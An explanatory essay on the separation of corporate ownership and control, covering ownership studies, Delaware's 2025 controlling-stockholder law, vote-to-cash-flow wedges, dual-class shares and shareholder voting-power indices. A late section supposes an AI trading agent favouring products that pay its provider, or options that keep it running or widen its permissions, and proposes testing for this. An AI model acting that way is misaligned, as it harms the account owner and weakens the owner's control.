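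In the 1930s, officers and directors owned only 6 percent of the common stock of the companies they ran, according to the SEC, and half of them had less than $20,000 invested there. Most of the very large holdings belonged to people who represented a controlling family. In 1962 the historian Gabriel Kolko argued that ownership and control were not separate at all. He pointed out that managers were the largest single group of stockholders in the country, and concluded that managers and major stockholders were practically the same people. But a manager who owns shares in other companies is still a hired manager in his own.

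In 1974 the sociologist Maurice Zeitlin reviewed the conflicting counts and suggested that the separation of ownership and control might be a "pseudofact", a claim that researchers believe because everybody repeats it. He was right that the consensus was much firmer than the evidence, but the conflicting counts don't prove that owners were in control either.

Cheffins and Bank reviewed this literature 35 years later and defended a modest version of the original claim. Ownership and control had never separated completely, and managers controlled fewer than half of Berle and Means's own companies. But studies since the 1960s generally show that a typical company among the very largest has no dominant shareholder. This finding about ownership is better supported than any estimate of how many companies managers control.

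### Newer ownership figures

The economist Clifford Holderness reopened the dispute by looking beyond the largest companies, and he called diffuse ownership in the United States a myth. He took a random sample of 375 American companies listed in 1995 and collected their shareholdings by hand from official filings. In 96 percent of them, at least one shareholder held 5 percent or more, and in those companies the largest block averaged 26 percent of the shares.

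Other researchers found far fewer large shareholders. Marco Becht, using a commercial database for 1997, found that 49 percent of companies on the New York Stock Exchange had no shareholder with at least 5 percent. Yoser Gadhoum, Larry Lang and Leslie Young found that 40 percent of 3,607 public companies had no shareholder with at least 10 percent. Among the 500 largest, 61 percent had no shareholder with at least 10 percent, and 86 percent had none with at least 20 percent, the threshold Means had used.

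Company size does not explain the gap between Holderness and Becht, even though larger companies tend to have more scattered shareholders, because Holderness's sample was in effect a random part of Becht's. Holderness may have had better data, but Cheffins and Bank doubt that this fully explains the gap. They point out that in 2004 Standard & Poor's began to leave blocks of more than 10 percent out of its share indices if they belonged to insiders, governments or other corporations. It found no such block in 79 percent of the companies in the S&P 500, 70 percent in its index of mid-sized companies and 64 percent in its index of small ones. These percentages ignore blocks held by investment institutions, but Holderness had found that a family was the largest shareholder in more than half of the companies in his sample that had a block.

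The biggest change in share ownership since Means's day is the growth of institutional investors. Mutual funds, pension funds and insurers owned 18 percent of American corporate shares in 1970 and 47 percent by 2008. *The Rise and Fall (?) of the Berle-Means Corporation* (Cheffins, 2018) reports that institutional investors by then held most of the shares in public companies. The law professors Ronald Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon had concluded in 2013 that Berle and Means's premise of dispersed ownership no longer held.

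Cheffins thinks it is too early to say that the separation of ownership and control has ended. A few large institutions could in theory combine to put real pressure on a company's managers, which thousands of small shareholders could never have done. But most institutions remain passive, and the growing index funds, which hold whatever is in an index and compete on low costs, have little reason to be more active. If Harrow's 7 percent belonged to an index fund, the company's managers might hardly notice that they had a large shareholder.

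### Delaware draws a line at one third

Unlike a researcher's classification, a court's finding that a shareholder controls a company can expose her to a lawsuit. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, a controlling shareholder owes duties to the company and its other shareholders. The courts there used to apply an open-ended test of "actual control", and they sometimes found that people with less than a third of the votes had it.

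On 25 March 2025 the state's governor signed a law, known as SB 21, that replaced this question with a definition. Under the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Substitute No. 1 for Senate Bill No. 21* (2025), a person is a controlling stockholder only if she meets one of these conditions, counting the shares of her affiliates and associates:

- she has a majority of the votes in the election of directors;
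- she has a right, by contract or otherwise, to have people of her own choosing elected to a majority of the board;
- she has at least a third of the votes and the power to exercise managerial authority over the company, which together give her the same power as a majority shareholder.

Several people form a control group only if an agreement, arrangement or understanding between them makes them jointly a controlling stockholder. Two founding families whose holdings the SEC's staff would have added together in 1940 may therefore count separately.

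Harrow's 7 percent shareholder is far below the threshold, as was Rockefeller with 14.5 percent. A founder who owns 32 percent, runs the company and has the directors' loyalty also falls outside the definition if she has no right to choose most of the board. A passive investor with 40 percent falls outside it too, because she lacks managerial authority.

Whether someone counts as a controller matters when she does business with the company. Her deal is safe from most legal challenges if a committee of disinterested directors approves it, if the disinterested shareholders vote for it, or if it is fair. A deal that takes the company private needs both approvals unless she can show that it is fair.

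*Influence Without Control* (2026), which draws on interviews with leading corporate advisers, describes how investors can now design control under this law in advance. In its account, a shareholder who stays below a third can lobby the managers, run a proxy contest or take a few board seats without acquiring a controller's duties. This gives the investor certainty, but other shareholders can no longer try to persuade a judge that her influence amounted to control.

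*Contract Rights and Control* (2025) raises a different objection. Another section of Delaware law lets a company sign agreements that give a shareholder wide authority over matters the board would normally decide. Since the new definition focuses on the power to elect directors, an investor could direct much of the business by contract without counting as a controller. By Means's standards, she might well be in control, like the bank that dictates policy to an indebted company.

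Lawyers also disagree about whether the old judge-made category of controlling stockholder survives beside the new statutory one. Some law professors say it does, a view that the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SB 21, § 144 and Controlling Stockholders* (2025) calls "jaw-dropping". The statute supports that criticism by saying that nobody is a controlling stockholder without meeting its criteria. But it also says the definition is for the purposes of that one section, which gives the professors some support.

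A shareholder of the energy company Clearway argued that the law unlawfully restricted the powers of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected the challenge and held that the legislature had acted within its authority, as reported in Stradley Ronon's *Delaware Supreme Court Ruling Upholds Constitutionality of Increased Protections*. The law also covers earlier transactions, unless a case about them was already pending or completed by 17 February 2025, according to JD Supra's *Major Revision of Delaware General Corporation Law Upheld by Delaware Supreme Court*. A later Chancery ruling, described in Skadden's *New Day, New Rules* (2026), broadly interpreted a different part of the law, on the independence of directors. The one-third line therefore remains law, although the Supreme Court did not have to decide whether real control begins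 there.

### When an AI system takes over the decisions

If Harrow's board handed pricing, purchasing and investment to an AI system, the list of shareholders would stay the same, because the system holds no shares. Larner would still classify the company as controlled by its management, Chevalier would still classify it as controlled by its largest shareholder, and it would still have no controlling stockholder under Delaware law. The woman who lets an AI system trade in her own account still owns all of it, so she would count as the controller in every study in the table, however many trades the system makes.

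This is partly correct, because somebody can take over the management of a company without gaining control of it. But because the classification is based on shareholdings, it would be the same whether Harrow's directors could switch the system off tomorrow or had forgotten how to run the business and now depended on the system.

The absence of a controlling owner doesn't prove that managers control a company, though Berle and Means often presumed it did. Similarly, the AI system at Harrow isn't necessarily in control just because no owner dominates the company and its managers no longer make the decisions. Control could lie with a lender who can dictate terms, an AI provider who can change or withdraw the system, or managers who leave it alone because they are happy with the results.

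An attempt to replace the system would be much better evidence, as the proxy fight was at Standard Oil of Indiana. If Harrow's directors dropped their AI provider last spring and the company kept operating, the directors controlled that decision. If nobody has ever tried to replace the system, the company belongs with those Means marked as doubtful.

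## What happens when someone has more votes than money at stake?

The largest shareholder of Harrow Tools owns 7 percent of the shares and casts 7 percent of the votes, because every share carries one vote. If her shares carried ten votes each and the others still carried one, she would cast 43 percent of the votes and still collect 7 percent of the profits. Economists call the gap between control rights and cash-flow rights the wedge. Hers would be 36 percentage points, or a ratio of about 6 to 1.

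The usual worry about a wedge between votes and money at stake is that someone can run a company for her own benefit while other people bear most of the cost. It is easy to show in theory why controllers might do this, but much harder to show how often they do.

### Getting votes without paying for them

Extra votes per share are the simplest method. Suppose a company has 100 shares and its founder owns 10 of them, with ten votes each. She has 100 votes and the other shareholders have 90, so 10 percent of the equity gives her 52.6 percent of the votes. In general, if she owns a fraction *a* of the equity in shares with *k* votes, and all other shares have one vote, her share of the votes is

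*ka* / (*ka* + 1 − *a*).

With ten-vote shares she has a majority as soon as she owns more than one eleventh of the company.

SpaceX used shares with ten votes each when it went public in June 2026, in the largest initial public offering on record. Elon Musk has about 42 percent of the cash-flow rights and more than 80 percent of the votes, according to *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026). Dual-class firms have two kinds of shares with different voting rights.

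A company can also sell shares with no vote. When the carmaker Dodge Brothers issued stock in 1925, four-fifths of the common shares and all the preferred shares had no say in electing directors. The bank Dillon Read owned 250,001 voting shares, an investment of less than $2.25 million, and had legal control of a company worth $130 million. The New York Stock Exchange then refused to list new issues of non-voting common stock. Means describes a way around this restriction at Cities Service, a company with about a billion dollars of assets. It sold H. L. Doherty & Co. one million preferred shares at their par value of $1 each. Each preferred share had one vote, while a common share had a twentieth of a vote. Doherty's shares carried 27 percent of the votes, which Means considered virtual control because hundreds of thousands of people held the rest.

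Pyramids create a wedge even if every share has one vote. Suppose a family owns 51 percent of a holding company, which owns 51 percent of Harrow. The family chooses the holding company's board, and that board casts the majority of votes at Harrow. But when Harrow pays a dividend of $100, the holding company receives $51, and the family's share of that is about $26. Adding a third company to the chain, also owned 51 percent, would reduce the family's share to about $13. Cash-flow rights are calculated by multiplying the stakes along the chain, while researchers commonly measure control by the weakest link, the smallest voting stake in the chain, which here is 51 percent however long the chain gets.

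The weakest-link rule is safe when every link is a majority, but otherwise it assumes that a minority shareholder can control a firm. Claessens, Djankov and colleagues (2002), in *Disentangling the Incentive and Entrenchment Effects of Large Shareholdings*, give the example of a family that owns 11 percent of firm A, which owns 21 percent of firm B. The family has a claim to about 2 percent of B's cash flow, but they credit it with 11 percent of the control because they treat a firm's largest shareholder as having effective control if it holds more than 10 percent. If A's managers decide how to vote A's shares in B, the family has no control over B.

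A stricter cutoff can instead miss an owner who has control. In the mid-1990s Peter Munk was chairman and chief executive of both the Canadian mining company Barrick Gold and a holding company, Horsham, which owned 16.3 percent of Barrick. He had 79.7 percent of Horsham's votes but only 7.3 percent of its capital, so his cash-flow rights in Barrick through Horsham were 1.2 percent. In *Corporate Ownership Around the World*, La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1998) thought that Munk evidently controlled Barrick, but their main rule required 20 percent of the votes, so they classified the company as having no controlling owner.

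Companies can also own shares in each other. If a family has 10 percent of each of two companies, and each company has 41 percent of the other, the family can direct 51 percent of the votes in both. The family's share of the cash flow is 10/59, or 17 percent, since the family and the other shareholders outside the pair own only 59 percent of each company.

La Porta and his co-authors traced the ultimate owners of 540 large companies, the 20 largest in each of 27 mostly rich economies. When they counted 20 percent of the votes as control, 36 percent of the companies had no controlling owner. Of those that had one, 26 percent were in a pyramid. Shares with extra votes made less difference, because holding 20 percent of the votes still required 18.6 percent of the capital on average. Sweden was an exception. At the engineering company ABB, which the Wallenberg family controlled through a pyramid,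 an owner could in principle hold 20 percent of the votes with 4.5 percent of the capital.

### The Van Sweringen railways

The Van Sweringen brothers built the most extreme pyramid that Means described. At the beginning of 1930, they controlled eight major American railways with an investment of less than $20 million. The railways' combined assets were more than $2 billion, over a hundred times what the brothers had invested.

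Means traced their investment down the chain. It made up 51 percent of the capital of the General Securities Corporation at the top, 8 percent of the Alleghany Corporation's below it and 4 percent of the Chesapeake Corporation's below that. It was less than 1 percent of the capital of the next company, the Chesapeake and Ohio Railway, and a quarter of 1 percent of the capital of the railway's subsidiary, the Hocking Valley.

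The first step, from 51 to 8 percent, is a much larger drop than a chain of majority holdings would produce. One reason is that the brothers controlled Alleghany through a large minority stake rather than a majority. Intermediate companies can also issue bonds and non-voting preferred stock, which reduces the controller's share of the capital without reducing his share of the votes.

Bonds complicate the comparison, because a bondholder has a fixed claim that comes before the shareholders' claims and doesn't expect to run the company. If only stock counts, the brothers had slightly more than 2 percent of the investment instead of less than 1 percent. In *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity*, Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis (2000) think that lenders are usually in a better position than minority shareholders also because they can write restrictions into the loan and demand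 repayment if the company breaks them.

American pyramids lasted longer than historians used to think. Congress passed measures against them in 1935, but Kandel, Kosenko and colleagues (2013), in *Business Groups in the United States*, found that most disappeared only around 1950, and 18 groups still existed that year. In about half the groups, the company at the top, such as the Pennsylvania Railroad, had no dominant shareholder.

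### How much waste will a controller accept?

Bebchuk and colleagues analyzed how a small stake affects a controller's choices. Suppose a company can build a factory on either of two sites. Site Y is worth $200 million to the company. Site X is worth only $120 million in total, including a $10 million private benefit of control, which goes to the controlling shareholder alone because she owns the land and can overcharge for it.

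She owns 10 percent of the company. From Y she would get a tenth of $200 million, or $20 million. From X she would get a tenth of the remaining $110 million, plus her $10 million, for a total of $21 million. She chooses X, which leaves her $1 million better off and the other shareholders $81 million worse off.

To put this generally, let *V* be a project's total value, *B* the private benefit included in it and *a* the controller's share of the cash flow. She prefers X if

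*a*(*V*ₓ − *B*ₓ) + *B*ₓ > *a*(*V*ᵧ − *B*ᵧ) + *B*ᵧ.

Moving the private benefits to one side and the total values to the other gives

(1 − *a*)(*B*ₓ − *B*ᵧ) > *a*(*V*ᵧ − *V*ₓ),

and dividing by *a* gives the result:

*V*ᵧ − *V*ₓ < ((1 − *a*)/*a*) × (*B*ₓ − *B*ᵧ).

The left side is the value she destroys by choosing the worse project. At *a* = 10 percent the multiplier is 9, so she will accept any loss below 90 in exchange for an extra private benefit of 10. If she owned half the company, she would accept only losses below 10, and if she owned all of it, none. The multiplier rises faster and faster as her stake shrinks. The Van Sweringens, with about 2 percent of the stock investment, would have had a multiplier of 49.

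The same arithmetic applies to selling a subsidiary. A controller whose private benefits equal 5 percent of the subsidiary's value will sell only for at least 5 percent more than it is worth if she has half the cash-flow rights, and at least 45 percent more if she has a tenth. Bebchuk and his co-authors therefore expect companies with this structure to grow too large and to keep cash they should pay out.

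The formula does not include her votes, which matter only because they let her make the choice and keep her job afterwards. This has an awkward consequence for the two usual measures of a wedge, the difference and the ratio.

| Case | Cash-flow rights | Votes | Difference | Ratio | Loss accepted for a private benefit of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder with ten-vote shares | 10% | 52.6% | 43 points | 5.3 | Up to 90 |
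| Musk at SpaceX | 42% | Over 80% | Over 38 points | Over 1.9 | Up to 14 |
| Family with two 51 percent links | 26% | 51% | 25 points | 2.0 | Up to 28 |
| Munk at Barrick Gold | 1.2% | 16.3% | 15 points | 14 | Up to 830 |
| Family with 11 percent of A, which has 21 percent of B | 2.3% | 11% | 9 points | 4.8 | Up to 420 |

Musk has one of the largest wedges in the table when measured by the difference, and the family with 2.3 percent has the smallest, yet under the formula that family has thirty times as much reason as Musk to accept a wasteful project. The ratio matches the formula better because it rises steeply as the cash-flow share approaches zero. But neither the difference nor the ratio shows how secure the controller is. Musk's majority protects him from being outvoted, while other shareholders could in principle have outvoted Munk at Barrick.

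The last column describes a controller's incentive, which the controller may not act on. Minority shareholders in many countries can sue, and a controller who wants to sell more shares later has a reputation to protect. Bebchuk and his co-authors discuss both limits but leave it to others to measure how much controllers actually cost.

### What the controllers did

Claessens and colleagues compared the ratio of market value to the book value of assets across 1,301 listed companies in eight East Asian economies in 1996. The ratio was about 6.4 percent higher when the largest shareholder's share of the cash-flow rights was one standard deviation larger, and about 5.3 percent lower when the gap between her share of the votes and her share of the cash-flow rights was one standard deviation wider.

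Company values fell steadily only when the gap between votes and money at stake exceeded 15 percentage points. Companies with a gap of 11 to 15 points were worth more than those with a gap of 1 to 10. The discount was clearest when a family was in control, and insignificant when the controller was a financial institution or a company without a dominant owner of its own. The researchers suggest that managers in those last two cases have fewer ways to divert money to themselves.

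A lower share price doesn't reveal what the controllers were doing. Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009), in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, looked at particular decisions instead. They had data on 503 American dual-class companies from 1995 to 2003, whose directors and officers together held on average 67 percent of the votes and 39 percent of the cash-flow rights. They measured the wedge as a ratio and compared companies one standard deviation apart:

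- An extra dollar of cash in the company was worth 8 cents less to shareholders where the wedge was larger, presumably because they expected insiders to waste some of it. This result is on the edge of statistical significance.
- Chief executives were paid about $1.05 million a year more, in a group of 150 companies where average pay was $3.5 million.
- When a company announced that it was buying another, its share price did about 1 percentage point worse over five days.

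The acquisitions also give the best indication of how job security affects managers' behavior. Managers who can lose their jobs have reason to care when investors dislike their plans. Among the deals investors liked least, the predicted chance that the buyer would drop the deal was 9.3 percent where the wedge was small and 0.6 percent where it was large.

Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick collected the ownership data that Masulis used. In *Extreme Governance* (2010), they found strong evidence that American dual-class firms are worth more when insiders have more cash-flow rights and less when insiders have more votes. A firm's value may also influence its share structure, so they tried to account for this with instrumental variables, which are outside factors that should affect share structure without otherwise affecting value. The estimates stayed about the same size but became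 less statistically significant.

### The price of control

Private benefits are hard to observe because a controller who overcharges her company for land, for example, will probably hide it. But she will want to be paid for those benefits if she sells. Suppose a company has 100 shares trading at $10, and somebody buys a controlling block of 40 shares for $13.50 each. The buyer has paid $140 more than the market price for control, or 14 percent of the company's $1,000 equity value. Chicago Booth's *The Value of Control* explains that the extra money reflects benefits that only the controlling shareholder will enjoy.

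Dyck and Zingales (2004), in *Private benefits of control*, also found an average premium of 14 percent, in 393 sales of controlling blocks in 39 countries. National averages ranged from −4 to +65 percent. Premiums were higher in countries with less developed capital markets and more concentrated ownership, as one would expect if control is worth more where minority shareholders are easier to exploit. An earlier version, Dyck and Zingales (2002), found the same average in 412 sales.

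This is a clever measure because it doesn't rely on anyone admitting to private benefits. But it covers only control that somebody sold, and only the benefits the buyer expected to take over. A founder's pleasure in running the company that carries her name won't appear in the price. The premium also doesn't measure how much the other shareholders lose, which in the factory example was eight times the private benefit.

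A related measure, the voting premium, compares the prices of two classes of shares in the same company. If both pay the same dividend, and the ten-vote share trades at $11 while the one-vote share trades at $10, investors are paying 10 percent more for the extra votes. At most American dual-class companies the high-vote shares don't trade publicly, so they often have no market price to compare.

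### Founders and their visions

Critics of this evidence doubt that the wedge causes the lower values. A founder who expects trouble might keep the votes so that nobody can throw her out, in which case the trouble would cause the wedge. Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira reviewed the research in 2008 and found that results often changed with the measure of the wedge. Much of the apparent damage from excess votes came from how concentrated the cash-flow rights were. In their new review, Adams and Ferreira still consider the evidence on company value inconclusive.

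In their data, the share of American companies that went public with dual-class shares, which carry unequal votes, rose from about 10 percent in 2000 to about 35 percent in 2025. They found no evidence that chief executives of dual-class companies stay in office longer than others, which is surprising if the extra votes are meant to keep them there.

Adams and Ferreira also discuss a theory that contradicts one of the conclusions of Bebchuk and his co-authors, who expect a controller with a small stake to block good takeovers because she would lose her private benefits by selling. In a model by Ferreira, Emanuel Ornelas and John Turner, the obstacle is that the controller knows more than the buyer about what the shares are worth and uses this to hold out for a better price. If she has control but owns only a few shares, she gains less from holding out, so a sale becomes easier. Which effect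 is stronger depends on whether she is mainly protecting her private benefits or mainly bargaining over the price. Adams and Ferreira cite one finding that supports the second view, which is that companies became more likely to change hands after insiders reduced their cash-flow rights and kept their votes.

In *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares*, Kim, Levit and Michaely (2026) defend the private benefits themselves, at least for young companies. A founder may spend years on work that is valuable only inside her own firm. Shareholders in an ordinary company can replace her once she has finished and keep the results. If she expects this, she will put in less work. Extra votes protect her from dismissal, and the private benefits she can expect help motivate her. The drawback is that she takes more of them the longer she stays.

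Musk made a similar argument about Tesla, where he doesn't have extra votes. He said he was uncomfortable with "building a robot army here and then being ousted".

If Kim and his co-authors are right, a wedge should be good for a company at first and bad later. They tested this on about 230 American companies that switched to dual-class shares between 1971 and 2022, and about 350 that switched back to a single class in the same period. They compared each group with companies that didn't switch, and measured value by Tobin's q, the ratio of a company's market value to what its assets cost.

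In the year a company adopted dual-class shares, its q rose by 0.21 relative to the others. Most of the advantage lasted five years, but it had essentially disappeared after ten. Patents, a proxy for the founder's effort, rose and stayed higher. Investors seemed to expect this pattern. When a company no more than 12 years old announced the change, its shares gained an average of 2.9 percent. The reaction for older companies was 3.5 percentage points lower, which made it slightly negative. The voting premium also grew as companies aged.

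This is better evidence about causes than a comparison of companies in a single year. The two groups moved in parallel before the switch, and a separate test based on different stock exchange rules in the early 1980s gave a similar result. But founders choose when to ask for more votes, and the parallel trends can't rule out that they asked when they privately expected a few good years.

The obvious policy would be a sunset clause, which turns all shares into one-vote shares after a fixed number of years or when the founder sells out. Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel have argued for such clauses, and in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (2019) they worry especially about large companies whose controllers hold only a small minority of the equity. Kim and his co-authors point to a drawback. They found that companies without a sunset clause lost value for a while when they went back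 to a single class, while companies with one showed no clear change. They infer that founders who knew their control would end had less incentive to work hard, so their companies had less value to lose when it did. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect and does not show that the companies with sunset clauses would have done better without them. A clause that takes effect after ten or fifteen years would also let the founder keep control for most of the period in which her votes seem to help.

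### A manager with nothing at stake

Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis wrote about shareholders. Applying their formula to AI systems is an inference, which none of the research above has tested.

The woman who lets an AI system trade in her brokerage account has all of the cash-flow rights and all of the formal power, so her wedge is zero. The system has no share in her gains and losses, and normally neither does the AI provider. For them *a* = 0, and the multiplier (1 − *a*)/*a* would require dividing by zero. The inequality it came from still works. At *a* = 0 every term with the project's value in it vanishes, leaving

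*B*ₓ > *B*ᵧ.

A decision-maker with no money at stake prefers the option with the larger private benefit, however much the owner loses. If neither option offers a private benefit, the formula makes no prediction. The ratio of control to money at stake doesn't help either, because dividing by zero leaves it undefined, both for an AI system that buys $100 of a named stock on instruction and for one that runs the whole portfolio.

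People, like software, can run a company with little or no stake in it. The Pennsylvania Railroad's managers each held less than 0.1 percent of its stock, which gave them a multiplier of more than 999, yet the railroad kept operating. How such managers behave depends almost entirely on what private benefits are available and what stops managers from taking them.

The benefits are easier to imagine for the provider than for the system. A provider that charges by usage earns more if the system checks prices every minute than if it buys a fund and leaves it alone. A provider could also gain if the system favoured financial products whose sellers pay for referrals, or shares in companies that buy the provider's services. A less visible benefit would come from organising the account in a way that competing systems can't easily take over, which would make the customer more dependent on the provider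 and more likely to keep paying.

Suppose the system has to choose between two funds for a customer. Fund Y would earn her $500. Fund X would earn her $300, and its seller would pay the provider $20. A provider that cared only about its own income would want X, even if X earned her nothing. If the provider also received 10 percent of her gains, it would get $50 from Y and $30 plus $20 from X, so it would have no reason to prefer either. If the seller paid less than $20, the provider would prefer Y. A performance fee can therefore give the provider some of an owner's incentives, although a provider that shares her gains but not her losses may come to prefer risky investments.

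This assumes the provider can get the system to act on the provider's preferences, which would take deliberate design or a training process that happened to reward the same behaviour. It also assumes the customer wouldn't notice and leave. She can disconnect the system with one tap if she has a reason to, whereas the controllers in the original theory are secure in their positions.

It is less clear what would count as a private benefit for the AI system itself, since it collects no dividends and has no relatives who could profit from a deal with the company. The nearest equivalent would be a tendency to choose whatever keeps it running, gives it wider permissions or earns it a high rating, even when this leaves the owner worse off. This tendency need not involve anything like greed, and it would not show up in a shareholder register.

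Masulis, Wang and Xie's approach is more promising because they looked at what insiders did with the company's money. A researcher could offer an AI system pairs of nearly identical funds, one of which pays the system's provider, and count how often the system picks that one. She could then make the paying fund steadily worse and see when the system stops choosing it. A rough counterpart to the block premium is the amount a fund's seller would pay to make the fund the system's default choice. If fund companies began paying AI providers large sums for that position, they would presumably expect to recover the money from the people whose accounts the systems manage.

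## How much voting power does a block of shares carry?

A wedge compares someone's share of the votes with her share of the money, but a share of the votes can be a very poor measure of power. Suppose three shareholders have 49, 49 and 2 percent of the votes, and a motion needs a simple majority. Nobody has a majority alone, but any two do together, so the holder of 2 percent can decide the outcome as often as either of the others. *Shareholder Voting Power and Ownership Control of Companies* (Leech 2002) uses this example to distinguish voting weight, the size of a shareholding, from voting power, the ability to turn a losing side into a winning one.

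Older counts of owner-controlled companies used thresholds of 5, 10 or 20 percent, which do not account for how the remaining shares are divided. The alternative is to calculate how often a block would decide a vote, given everyone else's holdings.

### Two ways of counting decisive votes

Suppose a company has five shareholders, one with 40 percent of the votes and four with 15 percent each. The two standard power indices both count a shareholder's swings, which are the groups of other shareholders that would lose a vote without her and win it with her.

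To calculate the Banzhaf index, which the lawyer John Banzhaf proposed in 1965, one lists every combination of other shareholders who might support a motion. The large holder faces four others, who can combine in 16 ways. If none of them supports the motion, her 40 percent cannot pass it, and if all four do, their 60 percent passes it without her. Her vote decides the other 14 cases, called swings, so her swing probability is 14/16, or 0.875. A 15 percent holder decides only two of 16 cases, when the large holder is her only ally or her only opponent, so her swing probability is 0.125. In general, a shareholder's swing probability is her number of swings divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹, where *n* is the number of shareholders.

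These probabilities add up to 1.375 rather than 1. Dividing each by the total gives the normalised Banzhaf index, which is 64 percent for the large holder and 9 percent for each of the others.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik had proposed a different count in 1954. Shareholders join a coalition one at a time, in random order, and the power belongs to whoever turns it into a majority. The large holder is equally likely to come in any of the five places. She makes the majority if she is second, third or fourth, so her Shapley-Shubik index is 3/5, or 60 percent, and the others have 10 percent each. In a company with *n* shareholders, each swing involving *t* others gets a weight of *t*!(*n* − *t* − 1)!/*n*!, the fraction of all orderings in which it occurs.

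### One block in a crowd

The two indices are close for this company, at 60 and 64 percent. They differ sharply in the case that matters most for large corporations, where one shareholder has a fraction *w* of the votes, up to a half, and a vast number of tiny holders have the rest.

In the Shapley-Shubik count, the block joins after some fraction *u* of the crowd, and every value of *u* is equally likely. By then the crowd has contributed (1 − *w*)*u* of the votes. The block makes the majority if this is less than a half and adding *w* takes it past a half, which happens when

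(½ − *w*)/(1 − *w*) < *u* < ½/(1 − *w*).

The block's power is the distance between the two limits, *w*/(1 − *w*). With 20 percent of the votes, the block is decisive for any *u* between 37.5 and 62.5 percent, so it has 25 percent of the power. With 25 percent of the votes, it has a third of the power. But Leech (1985) points out in *The Relationship Between Shareholding Concentration and Shareholder Voting Power in British Companies* that the Banzhaf index for either block approaches 1 as the number of other shareholders grows.

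The gap comes from different assumptions about how the other shareholders vote. Leech explains it with an interpretation by the mathematician Philip Straffin. Under the Banzhaf index, each shareholder in effect tosses her own coin. A large number of shareholders voting this way split almost exactly in half, so a 20 percent block is more than enough to decide the vote. Under the Shapley-Shubik index, all shareholders have the same probability of supporting a motion, and that probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. If the other shareholders split 70 to 30, a 20 percent block can't reverse the result.

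### The degree of control

Under the assumption of independent coin tosses, a pocket calculator is also enough to work out the probability that the largest block ends up on the winning side. Cubbin and Leech (1983) called this probability the degree of control in *The Effect of Shareholding Dispersion on the Degree of Control*.

Suppose the block votes for a motion. The others have 1 − *w* of the votes, and on average half of these, (1 − *w*)/2, also go in favour. The motion passes if the others contribute more than ½ − *w*. The average exceeds this requirement by *w*/2. If *wᵢ* is the holding of each other shareholder, the standard deviation of their combined vote is ½√(Σ*wᵢ*²). Dividing the margin by the standard deviation gives

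degree of control = Φ(*w* / √(Σ*wᵢ*²)).

Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls below a point *z* standard deviations above its mean. The approximation is good if there are many other shareholders and none of them is much larger than the rest.

- A holder of 2 percent faces 196 others with 0.5 percent each. The square root is 0.07, the ratio is 0.29, and the degree of control is about 0.61.
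- A holder of 20 percent faces 10,000 others with 0.008 percent each. The square root is 0.008, the ratio is 25, and the degree of control is practically 1.

The 2 percent holder's degree of control, 0.61, is only 0.11 higher than that of a person with no votes, who would agree with the outcome half the time. Doubling the degree of control and subtracting 1 gives the Banzhaf swing probability, which is about 0.22 for this holder.

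At Harrow Tools, the largest shareholder has 7 percent and nobody else has more than 1 percent. Her degree of control could fall almost anywhere in the upper half of this scale. It would be 0.77 if the other shareholders all held close to 1 percent, and more than 0.999 if they held 0.01 percent each. The studies that classified companies by the largest stake alone would have given Harrow Tools the same label in both cases.

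### Testing the indices on British companies

In *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices*, Leech (2002) asked which index agreed better with what people in business already believed about control. His data, from the mid-1980s, covered 444 British companies without a majority shareholder and listed every holding above 0.25 percent. For the smaller holdings, he tried two extreme assumptions, that they were as concentrated as the data allowed or that they were infinitely dispersed. The figures below use the first assumption.

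| Company | Largest holder | Second largest | Shapley-Shubik index of the largest | Normalised Banzhaf index of the largest | Swing probability of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plessey | 1.9% | 1.5% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Sun Life | 22.2% | 3.5% | 0.28 | 0.98 | Over 0.99 |
| Liberty | 22.6% | 22.6% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Securicor | 31.6% | 7.3% | 0.45 | 0.93 | Over 0.99 |
| Bulgin | 31.0% | 22.2% | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
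| Ropner | 41.0% | 6.0% | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The most useful comparison is between Sun Life and Liberty, whose largest shareholders had almost identical stakes. At Liberty, though, another shareholder had a stake almost as large. A 20 percent rule classifies both companies as owner-controlled. The Shapley-Shubik index barely distinguishes them, while both versions of the Banzhaf index separate them clearly.

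Leech had set his criteria for a good index in advance. He based them on Berle and Means's case studies, which had suggested a threshold for control of about 20 percent, and on the London Stock Exchange's rules, which defined a controlling shareholder as one with 30 percent of the votes. The index should almost always be close to 1 for a shareholder with more than 30 percent, often for one with 20 to 30 percent, and almost never for one with less than 15 percent.

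The Shapley-Shubik index failed, because even among the 19 companies whose largest shareholder had over 40 percent of the shares, it exceeded 0.9 in only three or four. The normalised Banzhaf index exceeded 0.95 in 18 of those 19, and Leech concluded that he had no reason to reject it.

He judged the index rather generously. Among the 30 companies with a largest holder between 30 and 40 percent, the normalised index exceeded 0.95 in only 11 to 14, depending on the assumption about small holdings. Among all 49 companies with a largest holder above 30 percent, it did so in 29 to 32, so "almost always" is a loose description. Between 20 and 30 percent, it exceeded 0.95 in 4 to 10 of 85 companies. Some of these low values are due to a strong second shareholder, as at Bulgin. In such cases the index may well be right and the rule of thumb wrong, which would make the rule a poor standard for judging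 the index.

The sociologist James Coleman objected to the Shapley-Shubik index on theoretical grounds that don't depend on any threshold. The index comes from a theory of bargaining in which the winners divide a prize. But if shareholders vote to replace a chief executive and profits rise, they all gain in proportion to their shares, including those who voted against the change. Coleman also saw no good reason for the formula to give very small and very large coalitions more weight than medium-sized ones.

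### Blocks that could combine

A company with dispersed ownership may have no single powerful shareholder but a few who would be powerful together. Leech first explored this with 16 of the companies that Berle and Means had classed as management-controlled. In *The Separation of Corporate Ownership and Control*, Leech (1984) called that classification invalid and thought the 20 percent threshold was too high. The published version, *Corporate Ownership and Control* (Leech 1987), is more cautious. Applying his rule directly did not change any of the 16 classifications, but he showed that coalitions of large shareholders could have controlled some of these companies. He concluded that the data did not support the separation thesis well.

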